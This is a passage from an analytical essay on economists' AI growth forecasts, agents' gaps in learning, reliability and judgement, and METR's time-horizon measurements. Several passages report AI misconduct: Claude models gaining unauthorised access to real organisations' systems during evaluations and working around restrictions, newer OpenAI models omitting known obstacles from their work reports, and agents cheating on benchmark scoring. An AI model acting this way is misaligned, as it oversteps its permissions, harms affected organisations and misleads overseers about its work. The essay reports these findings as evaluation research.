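The growth figures are the medians for each group. For the late 2020s, economists also expect 2.5% growth, which is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts the researchers compared it with. In the rapid scenario, they expect 3.3% for that period. They are much less sure about the 2040s, for which the median economist's 80% range in the rapid scenario runs from 1% to 7% a year. A typical economist who assumes that AI will outperform people at most work by 2030 therefore gives about a 10% chance of growth above 7% two decades later, and a smaller chance of growth above 10%, the low end of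 transformative growth.

Economists most often explained their caution by saying that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Their median forecast is that generative AI will assist with 10% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI could do most work better than people, the figure is only 24%.

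They also cited the shortage of chips and the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. An ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars and climate change could cancel out part of any gain. Several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has. A few thought that very capable AI might reduce output by causing social unrest or leading many people to leave the workforce.

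The slow spread of technology explains the forecast for 2030 much better than the one for the late 2040s. By then firms would have had nearly twenty years to reorganise around the AI of the rapid scenario, which economists expect to assist with 62% of work hours by 2050. Their forecast of 3.5% growth in those years needs another explanation, such as tasks that AI never speeds up. Here the economists are more cautious than Narayanan, who expects an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution within a few decades.

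### Has AI already overtaken the survey?

The survey closed in February 2026. In November METR reported a time horizon about as long as the five-day software jobs in the moderate scenario, four years before the scenario's date. If the rest of the scenario had arrived as early, the economists would have badly misjudged the pace of AI.

Most of the scenario has not happened. Physical tasks are the furthest behind. Robotaxis can't yet drive everywhere people can, and household robots don't do the dishes at human speed. No largely autonomous laboratory is yet a clear example of rapid advances in solar cells. If Narayanan is right about reliability, agents can't manage complex business roles without supervision either. Critics could argue indefinitely about the item on novels, because it is a matter of taste. Even the coding item is only partly met, because METR's measure is 50% success on test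 tasks, while the scenario requires success on almost all paid jobs at human cost and reliability.

Participants had to pick the scenario that fitted best overall, so one item arriving early doesn't determine which scenario that is. It is still a reason to give the slow scenario less than 39% and the rapid one more than 14%. But that would barely change the growth forecast. If economists raised the rapid scenario to 50% and changed nothing else, their forecast for the late 2040s would go from 2.5% to roughly 2.9% (medians don't average exactly). If they were certain of the rapid scenario, they would forecast 3.5%.

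### McCluskey's criticism

Peter McCluskey took part as a superforecaster and found the other participants' answers shocking. His blog post *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) lists his answers to equivalent questions in a related survey that February. He gave the slow scenario a 3% chance and the rapid one 49%, and he forecast American growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. That rate would make the economy about 250 times larger over the twenty years, compared with 1.6 times larger at 2.5% a year.

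His main objection is to how the survey separates AI's capability from its effects. The institute's researchers attributed 0.3% of the total spread in growth forecasts for 2030 to disagreement about how capable AI would become, and 16.1% to disagreement about how a given level of capability would affect growth. They concluded, contrary to an earlier argument by Cunningham, that people disagree more about the economics than about the AI.

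McCluskey accepts that this distinction may make sense for the next few years, but not for ten years or more. Once an AI system can run a company, people could start new companies with mostly AI staff instead of waiting for existing ones to reorganise, and the new companies would make the old ones obsolete. How fast AI spreads would then depend on how capable it is, and some of the disagreement classed as economic in the survey would really be about AI.

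The scenarios also stop at 2030, so two people who both assume rapid progress can imagine very different 2040s. McCluskey suspects that many participants imagined AI improving quickly until 2030 and then more or less stopping. He expects AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress is moderate or rapid, with the pace affecting only the date. After that, he argues, the economy would grow as if its population were rising very fast, limited mainly by how fast factories can build robots. He thinks manufacturing can often grow by well over 20% a year.

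He also doubts that the AI experts were typical. The researchers listed 2,209 AI industry professionals, before removing duplicates, and 30 took part. Perhaps those who saw the most dramatic progress were too busy to spend eight hours on a survey. That is plausible, but it would affect the AI experts' forecasts, not the economists'.

The economists would probably reply that their forecasts never depended on doubts about AI's abilities. In the survey, they were told to assume that AI surpasses people at most tasks, and they still forecast 3.5%, so agents' ability to do a week's coding gives them little reason to change their minds. A new company with AI staff would avoid the habits of an old one, but it would still need electricity, chips and, in many industries, a licence and customers willing to trust it. One economist, whom McCluskey quotes, added that AI would raise growth mainly while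 firms were adopting it, and that the easy gains would then run out.

This reply is strong for hospitals and power stations, where regulation and construction limit the speed of change whoever runs the company. It is weaker for software, advertising or accounting, where a new firm could enter quickly and charge less. It also doesn't answer McCluskey's point that if AI and robots could do nearly all work, the economy could keep growing by building more of them long after every firm had adopted the technology. A scarce input or a task that still needs people would have to limit that growth, but the economists' written reasons are mostly about delays rather than lasting limits.

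The two sides also disagree less about the next few years than about 2050. McCluskey's median estimate was that AI's effects on the whole economy would become obvious in early 2030. Until then, growth near 2.5% would be consistent with both views. If firms with very few human employees took business from large competitors, that would be an earlier sign that he was right.

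## The case that agents lack abilities most jobs need

A company staffed mostly by agents would need them to learn the business, work reliably without supervision, and decide well when no program can check the answer. Some critics think agents fall short on all three, and that this limits their use more than any slowness in firms does. Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site that large companies haven't rebuilt their work around language models because it is hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of the models, not because management is stodgy. If he is right, even a firm that reorganised well could gain less than it hoped, but a technical advance could also remove the obstacle much faster than Narayanan's "couple of decades".

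### Learning on the job

Patel spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for producing his podcast, and found that the models lacked continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience on the job. Many employees are not worth their wages for the first six months, but employers keep them because they get better. In the June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel gave even odds that AI would do a business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

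Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar complaint that October. *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025) reports that he thought an agent should be like an employee or an intern, and expected this to take about a decade. His example, given on Simon Willison's blog (2025), was nanochat, an unusual program he had written. Coding agents kept misinterpreting it because they treated it as if it were written in the standard way.

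Agents can use notes in files and longer context windows as substitutes for lasting learning. Notes preserve only what the agent managed to put into words, and the agent has to find the right one when it needs it. An editor who has cut two hundred interviews has a feel for which passages will hold an audience, but could write down only a fraction of it. A long context window keeps the experience itself, but the model has to carry all of it into every later step. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a store of experience that grows with every day and every user can't scale. People compress their experience as they learn, which he thinks helps them apply it to new cases. Training similarly compresses what a model learns from, because everything has to fit into a fixed number of weights.

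He also gives the optimists' answer that a model might hold those first six months in its context window. In the podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole*, he estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Six months of working days comes to roughly two million words, so context windows may soon be large enough, but using what they hold is harder. Amodei told Patel that performance can fall when developers train a model on short contexts and then run it on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skill at short jobs doesn't automatically carry over to long ones.

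In 2026, agents' memory systems still consist mostly of notes. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes large collections of text files, from which software selects passages to add to the agent's context. The results are often clumsy. Claude, for example, will answer a question about fruit flies and then explain how it relates to the user's job search. Agents are better at pooling information within a single job. In an incident at OpenAI, 1,200 agents worked together by sending over 70,000 messages on a message board, and those that had found useful information ended up leading. This coordination was impressive, but it doesn't show that agents get better from one job to the next.

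Developers can also train a skill into a model's weights before release, but this takes a great deal of data. Patel estimates that each skill needs at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes. By adulthood a person has heard and read around 200 million tokens, while a leading model trains on tens or hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that if AI companies were close to a humanlike learner, they would have no reason to train models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. This is suggestive, but a company close to such a learner might well train these skills anyway for the revenue in the meantime.

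But many firms don't need an agent that learns on the job. If a task recurs in much the same form, a developer can train a model a little further on examples of it, and every copy will then have the skill. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, says that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, he doesn't have to work it out again. But when an employee leaves, the firm loses that person's skill. Further training works well for processing invoices and much less well for jobs whose tasks keep changing, which include many well-paid ones.

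Patel still sees the same gaps in models, but he now expects superintelligence much sooner. Early in 2026 he would have put it most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected it by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still held that models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems, but "it can't be my video editor". He now expects automated AI research to supply the missing abilities. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has also brought forward his date for human-level AI, to 2028 or 2029, though he lists continual learning, memory and consistency among the unsolved problems.

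A firm could test Patel's diagnosis by giving an agent and a new employee the same job for six months. If the agent, working only from its notes and context, needed no more correction than the employee by the end, lasting changes to its weights would matter much less than he thinks.

### Reliability

Marcus has argued for years that neural networks suit work where rough results are good enough, because their failures are hard to foresee. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes a related argument mathematically. If a model goes wrong with probability *e* at each step, and the errors are independent, it completes *n* steps without an error with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, a job of 100 steps would succeed only 37% of the time. But the formula treats every error as fatal, whereas an agent that runs tests and repairs its own mistakes fails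 only when it misses one.

The reliability figures in Narayanan's July keynote come from a study by his own group, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the data format, or made tools fail at random.

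The consistency score for a task was (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. Scores were low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Oddly, agents coped well with broken tools, but several did worse when the same request was worded differently.

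The newest models did break the airline's rules much less often, and their stated confidence matched their success rate better. But they didn't consistently get better at telling which answers were wrong, and on the general assistant tasks some of the most recent models got worse at it. This matters a great deal to an employer because it affects how much of an agent's work someone has to check. Suppose an agent handles 100 refunds and gets 95 right. If it marks ten as doubtful and all five errors are among them, someone has to check only those ten, rather than all 100.

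The consistency score makes progress look slower than it is, because an agent that fails every time scores 1. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time becomes more useful, but its score drops to 0. At the top of the scale, consistency and accuracy have to rise together, so an agent that succeeds on 95% of all attempts scores at least 0.81, however its failures are distributed. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and its newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best.

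*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on every try, those five averaged 86%, and the best got 92%. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, and mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

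The researchers chose questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the test overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. It also tests models on single questions, not as agents at work. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says models made significant progress on it in the previous six months. Even so, a 14% chance of getting at least one question wrong in a small group of easy ones is high for a system that handles thousands of cases a day with nobody checking.

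Agents can also do competent work that nobody authorised. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company's wider review in September found four cases. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. In October the company reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

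Four cases in 481 million transcripts is very few, and all four came from tests built by one outside partner, without the safeguards of the released products. The October reports are more relevant to ordinary employers because they include internal use. An employer can judge a spreadsheet after an agent has finished it. If the agent has a live browser and a company credit card, the employer also has to control what it does while it works, which takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Honest reports from the agent would help, but Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest models are more likely than the previous one to omit known obstacles from reports on their work.

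At least one model has now worked reliably over a long job. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, spent five months building a simulated company network for models to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median run of about 15 hours. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than one time in twenty. Under LeCun's formula, any noticeable error rate per step would make this result nearly impossible. But wrong turns do little harm in a simulated network, whereas a business loses money when an agent issues a refund by mistake.

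The claim that agents are too unreliable already looks too strong for jobs where mistakes can be fixed. For other jobs, good evidence against it would be thousands of real cases in which an agent stayed within its permissions and had flagged as doubtful nearly everything it got wrong.

### Judgement where nobody can check the answer

Reinforcement learning needs checkable results, but Patel thinks people underrate a second requirement, which he calls "grindability". The model must be able to attempt the same task thousands of times from the same starting point. This explains why agents have improved much more slowly at using ordinary websites and programs than at coding, which had puzzled him because it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a faulty program to fix, but Amazon will block a thousand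 agents that try to make the same purchase.

Developers can get round this by building copies of popular websites, which coding agents should make much cheaper, but they can't build a copy of a court case, an election or a new business. The result may take years, and no one can rerun those years with one decision changed to see which decisions mattered. A person can learn from a few such experiences, but models need far more data, so Patel doubts they can pick up these skills the way they picked up coding.

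AI companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce general problem-solving skills that an agent can bring to a business it has never seen. Pathways AI judges that efforts to make this training carry over have not paid off hugely so far. The essay finds that even within software engineering, models that can solve open problems have worse judgement than an intern in many areas. Mowshowitz had a similar experience using GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, he finds it more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many of the ways that make a model useful, and he still does most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5.

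AI's abilities are also uneven in mathematics, though at a much higher level. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields, although it is starting to automate proof. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, without being able to do either. He is right that for well-defined problems, this kind of judgement matters less than people assumed. But Ord's point still applies to managers, because much of their work is deciding which problem to solve.

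People can often make judgement partly checkable by writing down what good work looks like. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests agents on building financial spreadsheets. To pass, an agent must get correct results and follow professional conventions, with a few lapses allowed. An AI judge marks the work against written criteria, and the best agents pass some of the tasks. Once such criteria exist, developers can train agents to meet them. This could bring a lot of office work within reach, though a marking scheme for a spreadsheet can't show whether the company should make the investment.

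LeCun argues that a system that learns mainly by predicting text never acquires a good model of how the world behaves, so it can't plan by foreseeing the effects of its actions. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds such "world models". The visual errors in *Humanity's First Exam* fit his view. But developers now also train language models on images and in interactive environments, so his description of them as text predictors is less accurate than it was.

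People who accept that judgement lags still disagree about what follows. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects models to become superhuman at engineering the large computer systems that AI research runs on. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, he argues that this will make experiments far easier without making the models very different in nature. Patel replies that advances in learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for images.

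Training agents on tasks with checkable results would look like a much better bet if an agent matched experienced people in a field that nobody can simulate. For example, it might run an ordinary business profitably for a few years without having been trained on that kind of business.

### How quickly predicted limits have fallen

Past claims about what language models can't do have often been wrong, and results on the ARC-AGI-3 test are a recent example. The test puts an AI system into small game-like environments, where it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, without instructions. This is close to what LeCun says language models can't do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

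The result is strong evidence that models can learn unfamiliar rules within a session. It is much weaker evidence that they can retain what they learn, or do work that nobody can check, because each environment is small and software scores the outcome. The gap between the two scores also shows how much performance depends on the software around the model. A firm that wants the higher performance may have to build that software for its own work.

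The UK's hacking test fell even faster. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

Karpathy changed his mind within about three months of his "decade of agents" remark. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he thought coding agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. He soon went further and called programming unrecognisable, though he still saw a need for human direction, taste and oversight, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work*. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, reviewing the wider shift in expert opinion, found the evidence behind it impressive but less decisive than it looks, and noted that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks.

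By October 2026 Karpathy was dividing the world's population into four groups by their experience of AI. In Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he estimates that about 6 billion people have barely used a language model, 1 to 2 billion use free tools for everyday tasks, around 20 million use the best models professionally, and only about 5,000 have internal access to the most advanced systems, which can do in weeks what might have taken top professionals years. Most professionals still see only a modest benefit. IlSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte* reports that he sees the clearest gains where people can express the work as goals, tools and checkable results. His reversal was mainly about programming, which fits that description unusually well.

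These reversals are a good reason to doubt claims that a limit is permanent. They are weaker evidence that the remaining limits will be overcome as quickly, because developers had a test to practise on for most of the limits already overcome. But even the sceptical forecasts of 2025 gave dates before the end of 2036. Patel gave even odds of humanlike learning on the job by 2032, and Karpathy's decade ends in 2035. If those dates are right, agents will gain the missing abilities in time, but firms will have between one and five years to put them to use.

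## Whether success on longer test tasks carries over to real work

Many forecasts of when agents will handle a month's or a year's work start from METR's chart of agents' time horizons, meaning the length of software task that the best agents can complete. That length has risen exponentially since 2019. Cotra's forecasts use the chart, and it shaped the dates in *AI 2027*. But until 2026 hardly anyone had data on whether an agent that finishes a week-long test task could also do a week of a firm's own work. OpenAI and Google have now published some, and agents' time horizons on those companies' own tasks look far shorter than the chart would suggest.

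### How METR measures a time horizon

A normal benchmark can't show a long trend because new models soon get nearly everything right, and researchers then replace it with a harder test whose scores aren't comparable, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. To address this, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put tasks of very different difficulty on a single scale, the time a human expert needs. It combined 66 short software tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds with two existing sets of longer tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. RE-Bench's problems are hard enough that experts get eight hours to make progress on them.

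METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or security, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the task with much the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times), which reduces the effect of one very slow person. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

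Next, METR staff choose a harness for the agent and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the agent six times on every task in the main set, up to a limit on tokens and time. Programs and people check for runs in which the agent cheated, and human reviewers decide whether to change those scores.

Finally METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a human expert needs, the agent's predicted chance of success is

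*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Each agent's chance of success, *p*, is modeled as a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, *t*. The equation is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β(ln *h* − ln *t*), with *h* and β fitted separately for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β), so it is far below the 50% horizon when β is small and the curve is flat.

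A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Their reliability also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR uses long tasks to mean work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

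### From seven months to 3.6

The first version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. Since 2019 the best model's horizon had doubled roughly every seven months. The later record looks like this, with all but the last row from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
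|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Behind the original ChatGPT | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | METR's November 2026 update | About a working week |

The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports the update's doubling time of about 3.6 months. The update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

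Much of the apparent sudden doubling in the speed of progress depends on the starting year and the tasks. When METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 for a version called Time Horizon 1.1, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models hadn't changed. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it dropped from 165 days to 131 when counted from 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when counted from 2024. The new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is between the enlarged test's results for those two starting years. So the November update supports the view that growth since 2023 has been faster than the long-run rate, but it doesn't show a further acceleration.

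A 2,000-hour task is 50 times as long as a 40-hour one, a difference of 5.6 doublings. Those take about 20 months at the newer rate and 40 at the older one, so the new starting point gives mid-2028 or early 2030, close to the dates calculated from Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

The individual estimates are much less certain than they look in the table. METR's range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 spans more than a year of progress at the newer rate, and Lee reports that METR staff urged people not to treat the latest results as exact. To set upper and lower bounds on an agent's ability, METR needs tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it passes, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

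METR (2026) also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons. The correction lowered some of them by 20%. The trend still holds, because horizons have grown more than a thousandfold since GPT-3.5 and the errors are mostly smaller than a factor of four in either direction. But these errors leave only weak support for claims about the last six months or about which company is ahead.

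### Success half the time is not enough for most employers

In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and readers took this as a sign that the test had reached its upper limit. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* pointed out that this was true only at the 50% success level. Horizons at 80% or 95% success were still well below that limit, and a graph based on 50% success doesn't show whether anyone can rely on the agent.

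The horizon would be much shorter at a success rate an employer could accept. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Putting both into the formula gives a β of about 0.58 and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. Taken literally, this would mean that a model that can do half a day's programming can't be trusted with tasks longer than a few seconds.

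Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model, in which the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. This is LeCun's argument about compounding errors, applied to time instead of steps. The chance of success then falls exponentially with the task's length *t*, as *p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*), where the half-life *h* is the 50% horizon. The same 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of an hour and a half, and a 99% horizon of about four minutes.

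The estimates of seven seconds and four minutes differ by a factor of nearly 40, and neither was measured. The logistic curve is convenient and fits reasonably well in the middle, but it may not fit near the ends. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect agent would score only 98%.

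Ord's model also has a problem, because it predicts an 80% horizon more than three times METR's estimate for the same agent. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, as GPT-5's results show when split into thirds. An agent that fails at a certain kind of task will fail at short examples too, which lowers its score on short tasks and flattens the curve in a way that no constant risk per minute can produce.

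But according to 4o4-ai's summary of METR's technical note, the logistic fit is sensitive to results on very easy tasks and tends to produce a curve that is too flat. Reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both of the largest changes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 3.1 hours and its 80% horizon about 54 minutes. From that 50% horizon, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 60 minutes. The two largest changes may belong to different models, so this is only a hint that Ord's curve could be closer than it first appears.

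METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% reliability are very similar, so it expects the true trend at higher levels to be similar as well. For a ten-year forecast, the rate of growth matters more than the starting level. Suppose the 99% horizon was seven seconds at the end of 2025 and has been doubling every seven months. It would reach a 40-hour week in 2034, or in 2031 if it started at four minutes. So agents could be very unreliable now and still do week-long work reliably within ten years, provided that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one. Nobody has measured whether it does, and Rabanser and colleagues' reliability study gives a reason to doubt it, since they found that consistency was improving much more slowly than accuracy.

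### How far the test tasks resemble work

The most thorough critique of the chart is Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which argues that the test provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Much of his case comes from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, so a task can't require much judgement about what a good result would be. Agents don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks involve using a limited resource efficiently, and a mistake rarely ruins the task, so an agent can usually try again when something fails.

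Lee adds that workplace tasks depend on other tasks, that it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and that colleagues can disagree about whether a job was done well. He worries that longer tasks tend to have more of these complications. If so, a test whose tasks lack them would resemble real work less as the tasks got longer.

METR itself acknowledges limits on how far its results carry over to real work. In its original paper, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in follow-up work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying only on automatic checks. METR states on its time horizons page that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though from different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks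 to differ by several orders of magnitude.

If the tasks agents can complete in some kind of office work are a hundred times shorter than in software, but their length is doubling just as fast, that work is 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at the newer rate and just under four at the older. A large but steady gap would therefore only delay the effect, while a gap that kept widening would be much more damaging to the forecasts.

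Witkin's other main objection is that METR drew its human times from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR agrees that the times are probably too long, because the people it hires lack the background of someone who does the job every day. A "two-hour task" takes a new employee or freelancer two hours, but may take an insider much less. There is also a smaller error in the other direction, because METR counts only the times of people who succeed, which on a hard task may leave out those who would have taken longest.

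If every human time were three times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same, and the forecast dates would slip by less than six months at the newer rate. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with the length of the task. It could, because the human data are weakest for the long tasks, which matter most for a working week. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had used estimates for the others. According to Faisal, the human times in the November update are also mostly estimates.

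Some successes may also be invalid. An agent can pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, or because it saw the solution in training. METR removed 15 tasks when it enlarged the test, some of them because they were easy to cheat or had faulty scoring, and it reviews suspicious runs by hand. About 15% of the tasks are public. 4o4-ai reports that leaving those out makes little difference for most models but cuts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. METR judged the model's high scores on those tasks to be legitimate. Even if they weren't, a 40% cut would undo less than one doubling of the horizon.

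Witkin is right that the chart can't show how many jobs agents could do, but he goes too far in saying that it is hard to name anything of substance it measures. An agent that does the equivalent of a week's debugging on a large, unfamiliar program has an ability that the agents of 2024 lacked, even if the program came with clear instructions.

### Work that no program can score

In its November update, METR tried to answer part of this criticism. Besides much longer tasks, it added some that require judgement and bear on whether AI could automate AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In the first, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored each design by whether it would help their own work, and found none useful. In the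 second, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

The first is an unusually good test, because the people who score the results are the ones who would use them. A year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar", in METR's words, whereas newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Apparently that still isn't good enough for METR to use the designs. The improvement suggests that training on tasks with checkable answers carries over somewhat to tasks without them, or that developers have found other ways to train judgement. But two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised that the models fell short.

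METR has also compared what an agent and a person would each have to spend to achieve the same improvement. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the two give equal value. Below it, the agent gives more value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already made 82 improvements that cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, so an agent had to find an improvement that many clever people had missed.

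METR estimated that people need about 16 hours to speed up the training by another 1%, which costs around $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up the training by about 1% and 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, the cost of 22 hours of human work at the same wage. The maintainer of the contest thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project in principle, though many weren't very original.

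This result is more encouraging for agents than the one on designing tests. The work was real and open-ended, and the best agents were worth hiring for about three days of it. But the human figure is very uncertain, as METR stresses, and ideas were still judged by timing. Agents could therefore discard their bad ideas without asking anyone, which METR's researchers couldn't let them do with a proposed test.

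### What agents finish inside OpenAI and Google

The best evidence on whether test success carries over to real work comes from the companies that build the agents, since their staff use them all day on real problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own, grouped by how long a person would need. The first two rows below are OpenAI's. The other two apply METR's formula to OpenAI's rates, using the geometric midpoint of each group's time range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the task length.

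| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, so they are only rough illustrations. Still, a 50% horizon of about two hours is roughly one-eighteenth of the working week METR reports for GPT-6 Astra.

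The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's long-run trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. This happened because agents improved more on the longer group of tasks than on the shorter one, which made the curve flatter. On these figures, task length was less closely related to failure in October than in March.

Success rates varied widely with the kind of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier". It makes an 80% horizon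 for all research work a slightly odd measure, because if agents keep failing at a quarter of the work for reasons unrelated to its length, they can't reach 80% overall at any task length.

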